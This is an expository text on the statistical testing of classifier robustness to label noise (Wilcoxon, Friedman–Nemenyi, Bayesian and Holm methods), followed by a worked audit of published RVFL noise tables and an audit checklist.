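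Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two learners. The experimenter takes the difference between the learners on each data set, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the differences that favour each learner. If the learners are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

In the scores published by Sáez and colleagues, C4.5 loses less accuracy than the SVM on 24 of the 32 data sets, and the test on the drops gives a p-value of about 0.0002. For accuracy at 10% noise, each learner wins on 16 data sets and the p-value is about 0.36. The results therefore support the claim that C4.5 loses less accuracy, but not the claim that it is more accurate at 10% noise, even though its average at that rate is higher (80.4% against 78.5%). Each learner kept the same settings on every data set. The SVM's settings put a heavy penalty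 on misclassified training rows, which encourages it to fit wrong labels, so a tuned SVM might lose less accuracy.

For more than two learners, the usual procedure is the *Friedman test*. It ranks *k* learners on each of N data sets, with 1 for the best, and averages each learner's ranks to get R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>k</sub>. If all the learners are equally good, every average should be near (*k* + 1)/2. The statistic

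(12N / (*k*(*k* + 1))) × (ΣR<sub>j</sub>² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4)

measures how far they are from that. If the result is too large for chance, the *Nemenyi test* looks for the pairs responsible. Two learners differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the *critical difference*,

*q*√(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6N)),

where *q* comes from a table and grows with the number of learners.

Demšar's worked example compares four versions of C4.5 on 14 data sets. The default has an average rank of 3.14, and three tuned versions have 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. The Friedman test finds a difference among the four, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two. Its critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/84) = 1.25, and the best and worst average ranks are only 1.18 apart. Had the plan been only to compare each tuned version with the default, there would have been three comparisons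 instead of six. The threshold would then have been 1.16 and the best version would have differed significantly from the default, so it helps to decide in advance which comparisons matter.

In a noise experiment, the ranks may be based on accuracy under noise or on the drop in accuracy that noise causes, and a paper has to state which. Ranking by the drop puts a constant predictor first on nearly every data set.

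### Objections to ranks

Whether the Nemenyi test finds a difference between two learners can depend on which other learners are in the study. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refined version of it on 54 data sets. They ran the test ten times, each time adding a different pair of learners from a set of five. The difference between the original two was significant in seven of the ten runs, although their scores never changed. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the original two, whichever other learners are included.

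Papers on noise-handling methods often include several weakened versions of the new method, which can widen the gap in average rank between the new method and a rival without any change in either one's accuracy. When the new method beats the rival, its variants may also beat it and push it to the bottom, but when the rival wins, the new method still comes second. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend pairwise Wilcoxon tests, corrected for the number of tests.

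Ranks also ignore the size of differences. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, give an invented example in which one method beats another by 81% to 80% on 30 data sets and loses by 10% to 95% on ten more. Average ranks favour the first method, which few people would want to use. Their remedy multiplies each rank by a weight that grows as a method's score approaches the worst on that data set. However, this makes the result depend on which methods are compared, too. The example includes a third, poor method that scores 8% on the ten data sets where the first method loses. The first method's weighted rank on each of those ten is 87 when the third method is included, but the same formula gives 4 when it is left out.

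A simpler solution is to report the score differences on each data set alongside the test and mark the worst cases. This is also more informative for noise experiments, because a method that fails badly on one data set in ten is hard to call robust.

### Bayesian alternatives

A small p-value doesn't mean that a difference is large enough to matter, and a large one doesn't mean that two learners are equal. Demšar later criticized such tests as a co-author of *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016). Its method starts from a broad range of possible differences between two learners and uses the results to calculate how probable each one is. Differences too small to matter, such as those of less than one point of accuracy, form a *region of practical equivalence*. The analysis then gives the probabilities that the first learner is better by more than a point, that the second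 is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

The clearest example compares a decision tree with a slightly modified version on 54 data sets. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value below 0.001, but the probability of practical equivalence is essentially 1, because the modification makes a consistent but tiny difference. For another pair, the p-value is 0.65, which is not very informative by itself, and the probability of equivalence is 0.96.

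The *hierarchical* version uses the individual cross-validation results and allows the uncertainty to differ between data sets. It still has to assume a correlation between overlapping splits, and uses the Nadeau–Bengio value. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) extends the approach to many learners by treating each data set as a contest that one of two learners wins.

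The width of the region is a judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses one point either way and acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. The analyst should therefore fix the width before seeing the results. For a claim about robustness, the analyst should test the difference between the two algorithms' drops. If a bank would ignore a difference of less than two points, two points is a sensible limit.

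### Several noise rates and many comparisons

Most studies test several noise rates on the same data. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026), for example, gives a separate table of mean accuracies for each rate of label corruption. Ten data sets at five rates do not give 50 independent trials, because a data set's results at 10% and 20% noise come from the same rows and usually the same splits. If the experimenter nests the noise masks, they also share wrong labels.

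Suppose A beats B on seven of ten data sets, and the winner on each is the same at all five noise rates. Two equally good learners would produce a score at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time. Counting each noise rate as a separate trial gives 35 wins out of 50 and a p-value of 0.007, but the extra noise rates add almost no information about whether A would win on an eleventh data set. The experimenter should either choose one noise rate in advance for the test or reduce each data set to one number, such as the average difference of drops, and test those ten numbers.

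Testing each noise rate separately increases the number of comparisons and therefore the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, 20 independent comparisons between equally good learners produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A table with six methods and four noise rates has 15 pairs at each rate, or 60 comparisons, and would contain three false alarms on average if the methods were equally good. Dependence between rates doesn't change that average, but it makes false alarms cluster. Test rows that happen to favour one learner can put it ahead at three neighbouring rates, which looks like a consistent pattern.

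The simplest protection, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It works even when the comparisons are dependent, but it makes real differences harder to detect. *Holm's procedure* gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
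3. Stop at the first one that is too large, and treat it and all later ones as unproven.

In Demšar's comparison of three tuned versions with the default, the p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Holm's procedure compares the second with 0.025, so it is significant too. The count *m* must include every comparison that the experimenter would have reported as a success, including any later dropped from the paper.

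### Standard deviations that are not error bars

Some tables average a learner's accuracy over all the noise rates and add a standard deviation. This gives 77.2 ± 14.3 for A, 77.4 ± 7.6 for B and 60.0 ± 0.0 for the constant rule, whose accuracy is the same at every noise rate. The standard deviations measure how steeply the curves fall. They would be just as large if the experimenter knew every point on the curves exactly, so running more splits wouldn't shrink them.

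A standard deviation across data sets mostly measures how much the data sets differ in difficulty. In the results of Sáez and colleagues, C4.5's accuracy at 10% noise is 80.4 ± 12.8 over the 32 data sets, because it ranges from 51% on a survey about contraception to 100% on an artificial logic problem. Bands that wide overlap for almost any two learners.

The spread across data sets becomes useful once the experimenter takes paired differences. The SVM's drop exceeds C4.5's by an average of 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3 across the data sets. Dividing by √32 gives a standard error of 0.6. This standard error describes how far the result might carry over to other data sets if the 32 resemble a random sample of them. That is a strong assumption, because data sets from public repositories are a convenience sample.

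### Wording the claim

Take the loan example with 25 splits, and assume that the experimenter chose 20% noise for the test in advance. The results support this sentence:

> On these 1,000 loans, flipping 20% of the training labels at random lowered learner A's accuracy by 6.0 points more than learner B's (95% interval 0.8 to 11.2; 25 splits, each with a new noise mask).

They support only part of this one:

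> Learner B is more robust to label noise than learner A.

B did lose less, but only under random flips, at one noise rate and on one table. A reader may also take the sentence to mean that B is more accurate on noisy data. A correct version would add that A was more accurate with clean labels and that neither was clearly ahead at 20% noise.

The results don't support this sentence:

> Learner A outperforms learner B on noisy data (80% against 79%).

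The interval for that lead runs from −3.4 to 5.4 points. The claim "A and B are equally accurate at 20% noise" is also unsupported, because a difference of three or four points either way is quite possible.

In *Robust Dual-Model Collaborative Random Vector Functional Link Network*, Quadir, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) claim that their method is more accurate and more robust than its rivals. Over 37 data sets, it has an average rank of 2.03, against 3.88 for the next best of seven methods. This gap exceeds the critical difference of about 1.5, so the claim about accuracy is well supported. But these data sets had no added noise, so the claim about robustness depends on separate experiments with flipped labels, which are in a supplement.

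*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) limits its claim by noise type and rate. Its model leads on four of six medical image sets at 10% symmetric noise and on all six from 30% upward, but the paper does not claim that the model is better under instance-dependent noise. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, the model keeps 89.8% accuracy at 50% symmetric noise, compared with 58.0% for the best rival. Much of this 32-point lead might disappear if the rivals stopped training earlier. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, stopping ordinary training early gained about 41 points on the same collection at the same noise rate, although the set-ups differ.

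## Auditing a published robustness table

A reader can check much of a robustness table using only the printed numbers and the class counts. *Advancing RVFL networks* (Akhtar, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) contains a table that is good to practise on because its format is common. It covers eight small two-class data sets, five levels of label noise (5, 10, 20, 30 and 40%) and six learners, and each of its 240 cells gives an accuracy and a standard deviation.

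The paper is about random vector functional link networks (RVFLs). These have one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, so training fits only the output weights, usually by least squares. The proposed version, H-RVFL, replaces the squared loss with one that ignores errors *x* smaller than a threshold ε and charges larger ones

λ[1 − (*a*(*x* − ε) + 1)e<sup>−*a*(*x* − ε)</sup>].

The loss in H-RVFL never exceeds λ, so a single wrong label can't dominate the fit, and it is reasonable to expect some robustness. The paper compares H-RVFL with an SVM, the plain RVFL and three RVFL variants. H-RVFL has the highest average accuracy on six of the eight data sets.

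Akhtar and colleagues described their experimental set-up in a supplement and published their code. An auditor should start there, because reading the code can confirm what they could otherwise only infer from arithmetic on the printed table.

### Scores at the majority-class baseline

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer* (1988) page lists 201 rows in one class and 85 in the other, so always predicting the larger class is right 70.3% of the time. In the usual versions of four other data sets, the larger class has 225 of 306 rows in Haberman (survival after surgery), 416 of 583 in Indian liver patients, 130 of 182 in planning (brain signals) and 88 of 102 in Pittsburgh bridges. Versions of a data set can differ, so it is best to count the labels in the file the experimenter used.

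| | Majority share (%) | Most common rival result | Times it appears among 25 rival results | H-RVFL, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 70.14 ± 47.65 | 20 | 95.49 at every rate |
| Haberman | 73.5 | 73.51 ± 4.03 | 17 | 74.49 to 75.15 |
| Indian liver | 71.4 | 71.36 ± 5.58 | 15 | 71.53 to 71.87 |
| Planning | 71.4 | 71.38 ± 7.69 | 18 | 73.03 to 74.12 |
| Pittsburgh bridges | 86.3 | 86.15 ± 14.87 | 19 | 88.19 to 90.15 |

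On the last four data sets, 69 of the 100 rival results are within about a tenth of a point of the majority share. Averaging over folds of slightly unequal size explains the small differences. Most of these rivals apparently predict the larger class for every row at every noise level, so their scores provide very little evidence about robustness.

The proposed method, H-RVFL, beats the constant rule on all four data sets, but only by about one to three rows out of 583 on Indian liver, two to four out of 102 on Pittsburgh bridges, and three to five on each of the other two. Choosing among many settings by their test scores could produce leads of this size by luck. On Adult, a large census data set that the paper uses without added noise, H-RVFL scores 76.07%, which is the share of the majority class, while the plain RVFL scores 84.28%.

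The constant scores also help show whether the test labels were damaged, which the paper's description of the noise leaves unclear. If 40% of the breast cancer test labels had been reversed, always predicting the larger class would score about 0.703 × 0.6 + 0.297 × 0.4 = 54%. The rivals stay at 70.14%, so the noise reached either only the training labels or no labels at all.

### Where a standard deviation of 47.65 comes from

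Four of the five competing methods have an accuracy of 70.14 ± 47.65% on the breast cancer dataset at every noise rate. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so with a spread that large around a mean of 70%, at least one run must have scored close to zero.

Suppose the file is sorted by class, with the larger class first, and the experimenter cuts it into four consecutive folds without shuffling. Rounding the multiples of 71.5 gives folds of 72, 71, 72 and 71 rows:

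| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rows from the larger class | 72 | 71 | 58 | 0 |
| Rows from the smaller class | 0 | 0 | 14 | 71 |
| Accuracy of always predicting the larger class (%) | 100 | 100 | 80.56 | 0 |

The four accuracies have a mean of 70.14 and a standard deviation of 47.65, which match both published figures. The match depends on how the fold sizes are rounded, since folds of 72, 72, 71 and 71 would give 70.07 ± 47.63. Akhtar and colleagues don't describe such folds in the paper. This reconstruction is arithmetic on their published figures, and it is consistent with folds cut from a sorted file but doesn't prove that they used them.

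If the folds followed the order of the rows in the file, the spread reflects that order and not the stability of the learners. For comparison, the fertility data set has 88 of its 100 rows in one class. The SVM scores 88 ± 7.3 there at most noise rates, which fits always predicting the majority class and getting 24, 20, 23 and 21 rows correct in four folds of 25. The same predictions on a file sorted by class would give 88 ± 24. Shuffling and stratifying the folds would have removed nearly all of this spread.

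### What 95.49 could mean

H-RVFL scores 95.49% on breast cancer at all five noise rates, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. These figures are consistent with accuracies of 100%, 100%, 81.94% (59 of 72 rows) and 100% on the same four folds.

This result would be remarkable, because the data set's documentation on OpenML, a site for sharing data sets, lists earlier accuracies of 68 to 73.5% for four systems and 78% for another. It would be even more remarkable with sorted folds. The fourth fold would then consist of 71 of the 85 rows in the smaller class, leaving 14 among the 215 training rows. After 40% of the training labels are reversed, about 88 rows carry the smaller class's label, but only about eight of them correctly. H-RVFL would have to learn from these training rows to classify all 71 test rows correctly.

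A much simpler explanation also fits. Suppose a model gives every row in a fold the same answer, using whichever class scores best there, which is the larger class in the first three folds and the smaller class in the fourth. It would score 95.14 ± 9.72, one test row short of H-RVFL's result. This could happen if the experimenter chose the settings separately for each fold by their test accuracy.

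The paper's results without added noise give some support to this. On Musk 2, a data set of molecules, the plain RVFL scores 84.59 ± 30.82 and H-RVFL 90.41 ± 19.18. In both results, the standard deviation is exactly twice the distance between the mean and 100, as happens when three of four folds score 100%. The remaining fold must then have scored 38.36% for the RVFL and 61.64% for H-RVFL. These scores add up to 100, as they would if one learner assigned the whole fold to one class and the second learner assigned it to the other.

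The class counts fit as well. Musk 2 has 6,598 rows, of which 1,017 are musks. If the musks come first in the file, they are all in the first fold and make up 61.64% of it. The training rows for that fold would then contain no musks, so a model could not learn to predict "musk" from them. Two more large data sets follow the same pattern. If their files are also sorted by class, predicting the most common class in each fold would score 89.84 ± 20.33 on Magic and 96.94 ± 6.12 on MiniBooNE. H-RVFL's published results are 89.86 ± 20.28 and 96.93 ± 6.12.

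So many close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't identify the cause. A scoring error that sometimes swapped the two classes could produce the same pattern as choosing settings on the test folds. Distinguishing between the two would require the order of the rows, the predictions in each fold, the settings used for each fold and the labels used to choose them. Rerunning the published code with stratified folds, and choosing the settings using only the training rows, would test the claim itself.

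The best evidence for H-RVFL in the noise table comes from spambase, a set of 4,601 emails on which every learner scores well above the 61% share of the majority class. H-RVFL leads the next best learner by four to six points at every noise rate, but its standard deviations are 14 to 17 points, so the same questions about the folds apply.

### Repeated results and missing information

The columns for the plain RVFL and for IF-RVFL, a variant that gives doubtful rows less weight, are identical in all 40 cells, including the standard deviations. This could happen on the planning data set if both learners predicted the same class for every row, but that wouldn't explain spambase, where both score 86.48 ± 6.51 at 5% noise and 85.51 ± 12.9 at 40%. The two learners also differ on 33 data sets without added noise, where RVFL averages 75.34% and IF-RVFL 78.61%. Somebody probably copied one column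 over the other. IF-RVFL was the strongest rival on those 33 data sets, so the comparison under noise may be missing the results of the most important rival.

Some scores also stay the same from one noise rate to the next. This is harmless when a learner always predicts the larger class, which gives 88% on fertility. But H-RVFL scores 90 ± 5.16 on fertility at every noise rate, which is two more rows correct. If it gets those rows right by using the inputs, its score should change by at least one row somewhere between 5% and 40% noise. The first thing to check is whether the training labels changed.

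The paper gives the noise levels but not how the labels were changed. If Akhtar and colleagues redrew labels at random from both classes instead of flipping them, the actual noise rates are half the stated ones. The table also has no row for 0% noise. The supplement has noise-free results for each of the smaller data sets, which could fill that gap if they were produced with the same folds and the same method of choosing settings.

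Akhtar and colleagues write that H-RVFL has the lowest average standard deviation on five of the eight data sets, but in their table it has the lowest on only three: breast cancer, fertility and Pittsburgh bridges.

### The same format in 2026

Three 2026 papers on other RVFL variants use the same five noise rates, and their noise tables also have no row for 0% noise. They are Quadir and colleagues' paper on the KRPRVFL network, *GBFRVFL* (Quadir, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) and *RoBell-RVFL* (Rahaman, Quadir and Tanveer, 2026). Each paper uses five data sets and describes a single 70:30 split, and the noise tables don't include standard deviations.

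When a table gives no measure of spread, a reader can still convert its percentages into test rows. RoBell-RVFL's accuracy on a set of heart patients rises from 85.19% at 5% noise to 90.12% at 10%, a difference of four test rows out of 81. Some percentages don't correspond to a whole number of rows. On the Haberman dataset, a 70:30 split leaves 92 test rows, and the 72.17% reported for the plain RVFL at 5% noise would be 66.4 of them. An average over several runs could produce such a figure, but then the paper should report the number of runs.

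The noise tables for KRPRVFL and GBFRVFL contain the same 150 results for six competing methods. Reusing results saves computing time and is fair if the new method gets the same split and noise masks, but the second table adds no independent evidence about the competing methods.

The Haberman results also show why the baseline has to come from the actual test rows. Rahaman and colleagues report that, without added noise, RoBell-RVFL correctly classifies 86.84% of one class, 25% of the other and 76.09% of all the test rows. With 92 test rows, these percentages are possible only if the classes have 76 and 16 rows. Always predicting the larger class would therefore score 82.61%, well above RoBell-RVFL and the same as two of its rivals. If the baseline were instead the majority share in the full data set, 73.5%, RoBell-RVFL would appear to beat it slightly.

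The same paper counts "haberman" and "haberman_survival" as two data sets. RoBell-RVFL's accuracies for the two classes are swapped between them, so they almost certainly contain the same rows with the class names reversed. The other two papers also list a third version, "haber". Counting Haberman once would reduce their 37 data sets to 35, which hardly changes KRPRVFL's lead in average rank, but duplicates can matter more in a smaller collection.

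Rahaman and colleagues also give overall averages under noise of 78.4% for RoBell-RVFL and 76.8% for the plain RVFL. Averaging the values in their table gives 76.3% and 72.7%. The correct figures are lower, but they increase the new method's lead from 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

### An audit list

The quickest checks come first. Each starts from something visible in the table.

1. *Scores close to the majority share.* Count the classes in the test rows and convert each learner's lead over the constant rule into rows. If most rivals are at the baseline, the comparison says little about noise.
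2. *A flat curve.* If the score is at the baseline, suspect constant predictions. If it is above the baseline and identical at every rate, ask for the saved labels and check that the noise reached them.
3. *Identical entries for different learners.* Look at a data set on which the learners score well above the baseline. If the standard deviations match there too, suspect a copied column. Look for the same data set under two names as well.
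4. *A very large standard deviation.* Try to reconstruct the fold scores, starting with a sorted file and constant predictions. With four folds, a standard deviation of twice the distance between the mean and 100 suggests three perfect folds and one bad one.
5. *A very small standard deviation, or none.* Find out what changed between runs. For a learner with 83% accuracy on folds of 39 rows, the limited number of test rows alone should produce a spread of about six points. A single value of three can be luck with only four folds, but a whole column of them suggests that the runs shared their test rows.
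6. *Percentages that don't fit the number of test rows.* Multiply them out, and ask about averaging if the result isn't a whole number.
7. *No definition of the noise.* Ask whether the experimenter reversed or redrew the labels, how many masks there were, and whether the test labels stayed clean. A constant predictor's score can often answer the last question.
8. *No clean row.* Look for the 0% scores elsewhere in the paper and check that they come from the same splits and the same search for settings.
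9. *One method far above every earlier result.* Compare it with published accuracies on the same data, then ask for its predictions in each fold and the labels used to choose its settings.
10. *Averages and counts in the text.* Recompute them from the table, including those that favour the rivals.
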